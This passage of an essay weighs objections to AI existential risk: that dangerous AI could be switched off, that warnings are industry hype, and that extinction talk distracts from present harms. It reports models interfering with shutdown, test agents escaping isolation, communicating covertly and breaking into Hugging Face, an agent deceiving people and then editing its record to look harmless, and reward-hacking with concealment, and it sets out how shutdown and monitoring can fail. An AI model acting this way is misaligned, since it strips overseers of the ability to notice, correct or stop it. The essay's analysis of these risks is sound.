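Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind familiar engineering measures, such as monitoring a system, limiting what it can get at and building in automatic cut-offs. The popular form of the objection is simpler: if a machine became dangerous, somebody would turn it off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote two questions that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 about an AI that was wiping out humanity. "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" was one, and the other was whether they wouldn't then go and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk himself, though he mainly had malicious use in mind. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has changed his view too.)

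Schmidt's questions depend on four premises:

1. People would notice the danger in time.
2. They could reach the switch, because some person or organisation would still control the computers that the system ran on.
3. Whoever controlled the switch would be willing to use it.
4. Using it would be enough, because no copy would carry on elsewhere.

The objection depends on all four conditions, so showing that one would fail for a dangerous machine is enough to answer it. It sounds like common sense because all four nearly always hold for ordinary software.

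### Turing's power cut and Russell's coffee

Alan Turing mentioned switching off thinking machines in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a BBC talk broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that even if people could keep the machines in a subservient position, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. This does little to answer the objection. His "even if" hints that he doubted people could turn the machines off, but he gave no reason for the doubt, and he was describing humiliation rather than extinction.

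Another passage in Turing's talk is a stronger reply to the objection. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) recounts that the mathematician Douglas Hartree had told listeners ten days earlier that a computer blindly carries out what its programmer has thought out for it. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but denied that "when we give it its orders, we know what we are doing", because the consequences may be impossible to foresee. People who cannot predict what a program will do may learn that it is dangerous only when it does the damage, which is too late for switching it off to prevent that damage.

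Stuart Russell disputes the premise that people could reach the switch. In his example, a robot is told to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable robot would disable its off-switch. In Russell's slides, it also uses a Taser. The example answers LeCun's point about self-preservation, because the robot has to stay on to fetch the coffee even though nobody programmed it to want to survive.

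Russell's proposed remedy is to build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. He and three colleagues worked out a simple case in 2016, in which the machine does not know *u*, the value of its plan to people. Acting at once is worth E[*u*], the average over the possibilities, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits, and a person who knows *u* allows good plans and stops bad ones, the result is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never less than either. Suppose the machine gives its plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 and waiting is worth 8, so the machine does better to leave the off switch alone. Its reason to wait disappears if it becomes certain what people want, and weakens if the person often judges badly.

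Companies do not build their leading systems like this. They train these systems partly by rewarding finished tasks, which is closer to the coffee robot. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told not to. How often they did so depended on the wording of the instructions. The experiment supports Russell's mechanism, but it provides little evidence about whether people could shut down a system that seriously resisted.

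### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to its technical report, the tests ran in an environment that it had isolated from the internet, with certain safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they spent about two and a half days. They were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research model, which carried out most of the attack.

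OpenAI invited METR to investigate. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), METR found that 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and 700 of them worked together on the attack.

The objection assumes that someone will notice the danger in time, and that premise failed here. The break-in ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI could have shut the agents down, but it learned that they were responsible only a week after the attack ended. Its report also lists two earlier signs, unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, describes another OpenAI agent that got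 into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 18 June. OpenAI told the Australian government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. The delay doesn't show when OpenAI noticed the breach, but a government can't order a shutdown over a breach it doesn't know about.

The critics' other premises held up better. Once OpenAI knew about the breach, it contained the agents, and in August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its newest models. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to its own researchers. Although the agents had used accounts on four outside services, OpenAI still controlled the model behind them, so it could shut the model down, and doing so was enough to stop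 them. The decision was also easier than it might have been, because the company had not yet released the model and no customer depended on it.

Critics can also argue that OpenAI would have noticed sooner under normal conditions. OpenAI stated in its report that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is a company's hindsight judgement of its own product, but alarms do sometimes work. When an agent under test at Britain's AI Security Institute began using false identities to deceive real people, an alert about its network traffic brought it to the institute's attention. The case is less reassuring because the same agent, when somebody challenged it in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

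People who warn about AI risk took the summer's events as close to a demonstration of the danger. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". It is unclear what the percentage measures, since OpenAI could still shut everything down. Cotra worries that later groups of agents could cover their tracks better and that companies could hide the problem, so people might not get another warning as clear. Both points concern whether people would notice a problem, and noticing is where the July record is worst.

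### When no single company has the switch

OpenAI could end the incident because it ran the machines. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains that whoever deploys an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. If the agent has spread a program that copies itself, people would have to stop every copy on each device at once. Hussein Abbass, another computer scientist, similarly thinks an emergency shutdown is possible for a system entirely under its operator's control, but much harder once the system has permission to act on other people's software and machines.

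In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied the hardest version of a shutdown, in which American authorities have to cut the electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. They ordered the possible responses from the most precise to the bluntest. The table below adds a last column showing which premise of the switch-off objection would be false if each response failed.

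| Response | Who acts | How it may fail | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the behaviour | Developer or deployer | The system conceals it, or nobody is watching carefully | Noticing |
| Cut network access and cancel logins | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds logins that nobody knows about | Reaching |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers that the developer does not control | Being enough |
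| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of contact or compromised | Willingness |
| Order networks to disconnect it | Internet and hosting companies | Blocking every path involves many companies and untested legal powers | Reaching |
| Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad | Being enough |

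The failure at the bottom of the table occurred in two recent events, when on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues add that a system can run on far less computing power than its training needed, so the places that could host one are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. Their analysis covers only moderately dangerous systems on hardware that people can identify. They think pulling the plug would probably not work at all if an agent could move to other computers faster than officials could find it and issue an order.

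People may be unwilling to use an off switch even if no machine manipulates them. Papernot expects the switch to get harder to use as businesses and public services come to rely on AI, since cutting off the computing power would stop their legitimate work too. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026 because systems built in the United States would carry on regardless. Geoffrey Hinton raised the possibility of manipulation in a CNN interview, reported in Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI, tech leaders say*. He said that a superintelligence would be better at persuasion than people and would talk those in charge of the switch out of using it. Colgan and colleagues argue more broadly, without assuming superintelligence, that persuading, deceiving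 or coercing the right people could cause several of the failures in the table, so a hostile system would try to bring them about together.

The off switch was once offered as a reassurance, but there are now calls to require one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most laboratories have ways to shut their systems down but that the law may need to require them, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes a Californian expert panel's recommendations that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown and that developers demonstrate they can carry one out. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the panel concedes in its report that models running on independent outside servers are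 difficult to disable, and proposes regular independent tests of whether models can resist a shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The bill may not cover the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to outside customers and to incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

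### Bad engineering, or a machine with aims of its own

The critics who wrote about the break-in mostly argued about what kind of event it had been, and said little about whether the system could be switched off. They argued that people had built a badly secured test and a program had done what its training made likely. Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, told the German broadcaster DW that the test environment was "very badly engineered" and that companies mislead the public when they describe models as escaping or lying. He also thinks a lot of the alarm is publicity. A columnist for TechCentral.ie asked where the air gap was, referring to the old precaution of keeping a sensitive computer physically disconnected from other networks. Glyn Moody wrote in Techdirt that calling software "rogue" unhelpfully describes it as if it were a person, though he still described the summer's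 incidents as worrying.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal, whose two writers say that they have no special knowledge of AI, explains the behaviour in most detail:

1. During training, some cheating went undetected and earned rewards, which reinforced both the cheating and the concealment of it.
2. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget.
3. It ran them in a poorly secured environment, with the safeguards of its commercial products off.
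4. The agents applied what they had learned, so nobody needs to suppose that they acted of their own volition.

Most of this is probably right, and it fits Hugging Face's judgment that the agents broke in to cheat on their test. But the agents still did something OpenAI had not intended, and the warners' third step, that machines might pursue ends nobody wanted, requires no more than that. Russell's coffee robot has no volition either. The Breakthrough essay objects that "misalignment" is incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. The word does cover both failures, but the July case involves the simpler one, disobedience, since the essay itself says that the agents violated their instructions.

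The writers make a stronger argument when they say that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and that every prominent incident happened while a company was testing its systems to the limit. They compare these tests to prototype aircraft flights, though people normally monitor prototypes in flight. The lack of evidence is reassuring about released products, but not about danger that starts inside a laboratory.

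Korman uses the objection to attack the people who warn about AI risk. He argues that many of them define superintelligence as something clever enough to get past any security control, which makes it uncontrollable by definition. If they are right, security work is nearly pointless, and the only hope is alignment, which means giving machines the right goals. He thinks this belief has led the laboratories to neglect ordinary precautions, and that the warners are therefore themselves the risk. His logical point is a good one, because a definition can't show that a machine anyone might actually build would get past every control. His causal claim is harder to accept on the evidence he gives, since companies neglect security for many other reasons, including cost. Improving security is also compatible with working on goals, and a warner who worries that a dangerous machine might go unnoticed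 has good reason to want better monitoring.

This engineering reading of such events existed long before 2026, so it would be unfair to call it an excuse invented after the break-in. A reader commented on *The kill switch* (2016), a post on the philosophy of mind blog Conscious Entities, that a program nobody can turn off is "usually bad programming", and Hartree's remark of 1951 is similar in spirit. But the engineering reading fits poorly with Schmidt's reassurance. Schmidt assumed that operators would notice trouble and act, while the columnist at TechCentral.ie describes security failures that are routine throughout industry. If that is true, operators are less likely to notice trouble and reach the switch, whatever goals the machine does or doesn't have.

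### Many chances to step in

The other successor to this objection is that people would have many chances to change course, rather than relying on one switch at the end. The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in *Noema* magazine in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and so would have a reason to preserve humanity. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, they argued, and humanity could reconsider at many milestones on the way there. Steven Pinker focused on the earliest of these, the decision to build the machine, and wrote that the answer to an all-powerful, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one."

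Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and reconstruct it as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing through several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down.
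3. At any checkpoint people encounter, they have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions at these points.

The argument is stronger than Schmidt's because it doesn't need every safeguard to work. If people had an even chance of missing each of five independent checkpoints, they would miss all five only about 3% of the time (1/32). But the checkpoints may not be independent, because a common cause, such as a race between companies or a system that hides what it is doing, could make people miss all of them. If there were a 20% chance of that, the chance of missing all five would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/32, or about 22%.

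Swoboda and colleagues mainly object that four of the five checkpoints come after the superintelligence exists, when it may be too late. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, break into military networks, and leave copies of itself in many places. It might also embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause serious disruption. Korman's complaint applies to them, since much of this follows from how they define superintelligence. Their objection is strongest where it assumes the least about the machine's abilities, because computers that businesses depend on are hard to switch off even when nobody is resisting. The point about dependence on people also has a gap, because a system could need people alive without needing them in charge, and the AI risk claim includes a permanent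 loss of human power.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before anyone builds the machine is more promising, but say it rests on two assumptions. The first is that people will recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, yet models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict and still don't fully understand. The second is that everyone able to build it will agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no laboratory joined. (Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the institute.) Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies unwilling to pause while profits were small would not pause when the stakes were highest.

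Events since then count somewhat against that inference. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and the heads of rival companies backed a call to slow down. However, the pause lasted two weeks and came after another company had reported an attack, whereas Pinker's checkpoint requires every developer to stop permanently, before any attack prompts them to.

The critics' conclusion is also weaker than it first appears, because people may not intervene even when they can. The 2023 letter was itself an attempt to use a checkpoint, as Swoboda and colleagues observe. Richards and his co-authors say that if governments were building autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, people should do everything they could to stop them. A critic who argues this way accepts that action is needed, and disagrees with those who warn about AI over which checkpoint to defend and how soon.

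## The objection that the danger is industry hype

Gary McGraw suspected that much of the alarm over the July break-in was publicity. By the autumn of 2026 many critics were making the same complaint about AI risk in general, usually with the word "hype". Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), use the word for making a product sound so grand that people feel they must buy it or invest in it early or miss out. (Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna is a sociologist who used to work on Google's AI ethics team.) But critics who call AI risk hype may be making any of three claims:

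- *Exaggeration*: companies overstate what AI can do.
- *Advertising*: warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful.
- *Guesswork*: p(doom) figures are guesses that people present as measurements.

The hype objection combines several claims that can be true or false independently, and some critics accept only some of them. Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, calls the evidence that AI is heading for superintelligence flimsy, but he has attended AI risk conferences and says they are "not full of cynics and frauds". Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings can be advertising even if the risks are real. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, dismisses percentage estimates of extinction risk as guesswork, but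 he thinks AI has started to do some frightening things and that the warnings are terrible marketing.

The claim that the warnings are exaggerated would, if true, weaken the first two steps of the warners' argument. The claim that they are advertising would weaken only the speaker's credibility, and the claim that the estimates are guesswork concerns only the final number. Bender and Hanna make all three claims and see them as connected. They call p(doom) a "ruse" that fills people with awe at a technology that doesn't deserve it, while its makers get rich.

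### How old the charge is

Sceptics were already calling warnings about AI "hype" before ChatGPT. In 2021 Yampolskiy listed the word among the names they had used, along with "alarmism", "technopanic" and "nerd Apocalypse". His long classification of objections includes "Keep it Quiet", the argument that talk of danger could cost researchers their funding and bring in regulators, but not the nearly opposite complaint that warnings sell AI. Yampolskiy also expected commercial bias to make companies deny the danger of AI, as tobacco and oil companies had denied the dangers of their products.

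An earlier hint of the advertising claim came in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it, and some researchers accused the company of courting publicity. In 2021 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts sellers' inflated claims and turns them into warnings. He was mostly complaining about academics and journalists. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applies the word to the industry's own "hyperbolic self-criticism".

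The charge that the danger is industry hype became common after ChatGPT. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, an article in New Lines Magazine, appeared within weeks of the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The charge surged again after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He clearly expected to be accused of hype, because he added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

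A change in who was giving the warnings partly explains the timing of this objection. Bostrom and Hawking had no product to promote, so nobody could sensibly accuse them of hype. From 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were signing the warnings, and it became reasonable to suspect a commercial motive, whether or not the older objections had failed.

### Are the abilities exaggerated?

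Bender and Hanna argue for exaggeration in roughly this way:

1. "AI" is a marketing term for unlike tools, which decide on loans, match faces, recommend films, transcribe speech or generate text.
2. Calling them all by one name makes success with one look like progress with the rest.
3. Text generators strengthen the illusion, because people who read fluent sentences can hardly help imagining a mind behind them. But a language model captures only which pieces of words go with which, and not what people use the words to mean.
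4. Sellers excuse today's faults by pointing to what later versions will do.

Bender calls the last habit "citations to the future" in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast interview. She points out that nobody sells a car by promising that next year's model will use less petrol. In the autumn of 2026, an essayist in Prospect made the related complaint that definitions of artificial general intelligence cover only the abilities that companies can grade and sell. The definitions leave out things like empathy, the essayist says, so we learn little about human intelligence from them. The essayist adds that the real successes of recent years come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

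The launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 3 September 2026 is a good test of this objection because both sides can use it. The relevant benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and fewer actions earn a higher score. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%.

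ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for Astra, which differ in what the model could remember. In the standard set-up, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other set-up uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The table shows some of the results by how much reasoning the testers allowed.

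| Reasoning allowed | Standard set-up | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with its memory intact and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning under the standard rules. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

Critics who see hype can point to OpenAI's launch of Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, tested Astra with a harness and Sol without one. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, though The Next Web had itself printed the unfair one. Fortune found that OpenAI had altered five figures in its launch post after publishing it. Astra's rate of false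 statements, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs tests under different conditions until the number improves. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points. ARC Prize declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence because ARC Prize's games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and goals.

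So the launch figures were inflated, but the progress was still enormous. Even on the lowest figure, the best score rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. The higher number was also not a trick invented for the launch, since OpenAI had complained five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard set-up threw away its models' reasoning. The Next Web adds that any developer can use the same features, and that with software from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5, a rival model from Anthropic, went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

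Comparing two companies' models requires the standard set-up, so that both are tested under the same conditions. But the higher score is the better guide to how dangerous a model could be, since anyone trying to get the most out of Astra would keep its memory between moves. With its memory kept, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had taken its human baseline from about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles.

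Astra's results in these games are hard to reconcile with the broader claims that AI progress is exaggerated. Salvaggio had argued in October 2025 that many apparent improvements were changes in presentation, and that people mistook smoother sentences for better reasoning, but the games don't involve writing prose. Astra is also a general-purpose model, unlike AlphaFold. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, objects that they consider only text prediction and ignore what models gain from reinforcement learning, and Astra's results suggest that this omission matters. Bender could still say that Astra doesn't understand the games as people do, but her book, which went to press in late 2024, makes the stronger claim that talk of powerful machines is itself the con.

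### Warnings as advertising

The claim that the warnings are advertising could still be true, because a warning may help sell a product that works. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, makes this argument best. He says AI companies have raised vast sums for a business that nobody has yet shown to be profitable enough to justify them. They therefore need the public to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He jokes that a system able to do that should have no trouble with a customer's office email. Serazio thinks the warnings serve this purpose whether or not the people giving them intend it. Bender and Hanna agree that sellers sometimes believe their own marketing, but think it hardly matters.

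Other critics suspect the warnings are more calculated. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, contends that stories of agents "escaping" generate press and impress investors, and asks why anyone would trust the industry's account of its own technology. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), interprets insiders' warnings of extinction as claims that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, told a conference in New Delhi in October that the warnings were great public relations and an effective way to convince investors. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he added that they also help companies obtain rules against cheaper rivals,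 which is a separate objection.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer makes a more careful argument in a September 2026 column for GZERO Media. He thinks the leaders of AI companies exaggerate, some subconsciously and some strategically, but that the underlying risks are real. He expects crises, including cyberattacks and possibly loss of life, and wants an international body modelled on a central bank to govern AI. He also notes that even a call to slow down can suit a company. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and both were struggling to finance and build enough data centres, a problem that a slower race would have eased.

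How far a motive like this should discount a warning depends on how likely companies would be to give it if there were no real danger. Suppose a listener gives catastrophe a 5% chance, and thinks that company heads would certainly speak up if the danger were real (90%) but might well do so anyway (30%). On hearing the warning, the listener should move to

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%.

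If warnings are such good advertising that company heads would give them 80% of the time even without a real danger, the same calculation gives just under 6%, and the listener has learned almost nothing from the warning. The Prospect essayist complains that journalists overlooked this and assumed that those who make the technology must know best. A BBC presenter could only say "Wow" when Hinton called a better than 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable".

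The hype objection is a reason to discount warnings from people who gain by them, but many of the people warning about AI don't. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Hanna told KQED that the lead author of *AI 2027* works at OpenAI, but that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left in 2024 and had been prepared to lose his shares rather than promise not to criticise the company. Kantrowitz points out that speaking against the laboratories can also be a good career, with podcasts, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. He is right to count this as a motive for whistleblowers, but it is different from an interest in selling AI.

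If warnings were merely advertising, companies should avoid any action that seriously hurts their business. OpenAI has not always done so. On 20 September, after the two-week pause in August, an agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing all other training of its most capable models, as well as any testing or use of them that involved tools. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had also called for mandatory national regulation in September.

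The shelved release is the best evidence here, because OpenAI gave up sales and let rivals catch up. But it shows only that OpenAI took a fault in its own product seriously, which a company might do from fear of lawsuits. A company gives up little by calling for regulation until a legislature acts on the call. Anthropic's restraint is harder to measure, and by Dario Amodei's own comparison the company is still moving faster than before. He told CNBC that AI's help with building AI was like going from 60 miles an hour to 200, and that Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90 and spend the rest of the gain on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

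The journalist Matthew Yglesias gave the simplest reply in Slow Boring's *It's not "bad marketing" from A.I. companies*, some months before the September panic. He thinks that telling the public your product may cause extinction and mass unemployment is such bad messaging that people should stop treating it as messaging. OpenAI's founders held these beliefs before they had anything to sell. He has talked to its communications staff, who try to present AI more soothingly, as an ordinary tool that makes people more productive, but their bosses keep undermining them. He also says investors can see that the talk alarms voters. Kantrowitz made a similar argument in September, when politicians were using the warnings to demand hearings and a halt to new data centres. He thought the episode could damage both companies' plans to sell shares, and that if it was marketing it was "a massive failure".

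Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The advertisements he describes offer help with a book club, a child's fan letter or a eulogy. Companies therefore seem to prefer reassurance when they advertise to customers, so if talk of danger is also advertising, it would have to be aimed mainly at investors. Serazio himself draws a different conclusion from the commercials.

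Critics answered that the share sales went ahead and did very well. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The list of risks in its prospectus, the document for potential buyers, opens with "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Victor Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026). The shares closed the first day 17% above their offer price.

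That refutes the idea that warnings scare investors away, but it is weak evidence that the warnings attracted them. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) notes that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, so the warning is closer to a legal precaution than to a boast. Investors also had a plainer reason to buy, since WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that revenue in the first half of the year rose 1,300% to $16.3 billion. Tangermann says the company's market value is far below the $2 trillion that people had first expected, but he also mentions worries about debt and a scandal at Nvidia, so the lower value doesn't show that the warnings put investors off either.

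The sharpest criticism of the listing came from people who themselves warn about AI's dangers. More than 80 researchers, executives and academics, including Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Tegmark complains that the company's leaders warn in public about AI that improves itself, while boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". If he's right, Anthropic promotes the ability to investors directly. Serazio's argument also requires that the danger add to the appeal for people who have already heard about the ability, and nobody in this dispute has shown that it does. Researchers could test this by giving investors the same account of a company's products with and without the warnings, and asking what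 they would pay.

### Guesses with a percentage sign

*The AI Con* opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom). The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think the notation makes fantasy look like a sophisticated metric. Kantrowitz, who rejects the rest of their case, agrees on this point and calls the risk "completely unquantifiable". Jones remarks that the numbers are round. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and others soon offered 20% or 30%.

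According to this objection, people who hear a percentage assume that somebody counted cases or ran a tested model. Nobody has done either for human extinction by AI, and nobody could have counted cases, so the figure reflects how worried the speaker is, in a form that hides this. All of that seems correct. The estimates at Schumer's forum support it because they ran from one end of the scale to the other, and informed people measuring the same thing don't usually disagree that much.

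Such numbers are imprecise. Multiplying 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the illustrative chances for the first four steps of the warners' argument, gave a p(doom) of about 5%. If each chance could be wrong by 0.2 either way, the result could be anywhere from 0.4% (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) to 21% (1 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). Someone with that much uncertainty would most honestly report the whole range, whose top is more than fifty times its bottom.

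Calling the risk "unquantifiable" goes too far if it means that people should do without any estimate. Suppose a safety law would cost *C* and cut the probability of catastrophe, *p*, by a fraction *r*, and the catastrophe would cause a loss *L*. The law is worth having if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. A legislator who declines to name *p* still votes, and the vote implies that *p* is above or below *C*/(*rL*). Critics make estimates too. When Ng says that a company can't wipe out humanity because "technology just doesn't work that way", he is putting p(doom) near zero, and he has no more past cases to base his estimate on than Hubinger has.

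A p(doom) figure would be more informative if it met some ordinary conditions, the first being that it specify a definite event and a date. Hubinger's figure does both, but many others combine extinction with a permanent loss of human power, or leave out whether they assume that governments will act. This is part of Bremmer's complaint about vagueness. When an interviewer pressed Coxon on how AI would end humanity, he mentioned a new virus and a hacking spree that brought down infrastructure. Bremmer replied that these were crises, not the end of civilisation.

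It also helps to show the separate probabilities behind an estimate such as 10%, so that critics can say which one looks wrong instead of only accepting or rejecting the total. Evidence such as the Hugging Face break-in can then bear on one probability without settling the others.

A forecaster's record matters most, but nobody can build one by forecasting extinction. If it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast, and a century of survival wouldn't refute a 10% estimate. People can instead check how the same forecaster does on nearer questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by June or whether an agent will break out of a company's network this year. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score for this, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50%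 scores 0.25. A good score on hundreds of questions about AI is some reason to take a forecaster's extinction estimate seriously, though a weaker one than the estimate's precision suggests, because skill at forecasting next year's benchmarks may not carry over to an event without precedent.

Forecasters should say in advance what would change their p(doom), and by how much. A p(doom) that stays at 10% whatever happens in the labs only shows which side the forecaster is on, and so does a p(doom) of zero.

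## The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A critic can accept a warner's p(doom) and still object to how much time people spend discussing it. On this view, talk of extinction uses up limited attention, money and political effort, so the people AI is already hurting get less help. The objection targets step five of the warners' argument, and it was one of the most common replies to the warnings of 2023.

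### What the critics wanted people to look at

The DAIR Institute (2023), Timnit Gebru's research group, answered the pause letter on 31 March. Gebru wrote the reply with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, her co-authors on an earlier paper about the risks of language models. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic text and images were spreading, and a few people were gaining more and more power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

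These critics wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products put out. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies had used, and workers traumatised by filtering what the models produce.

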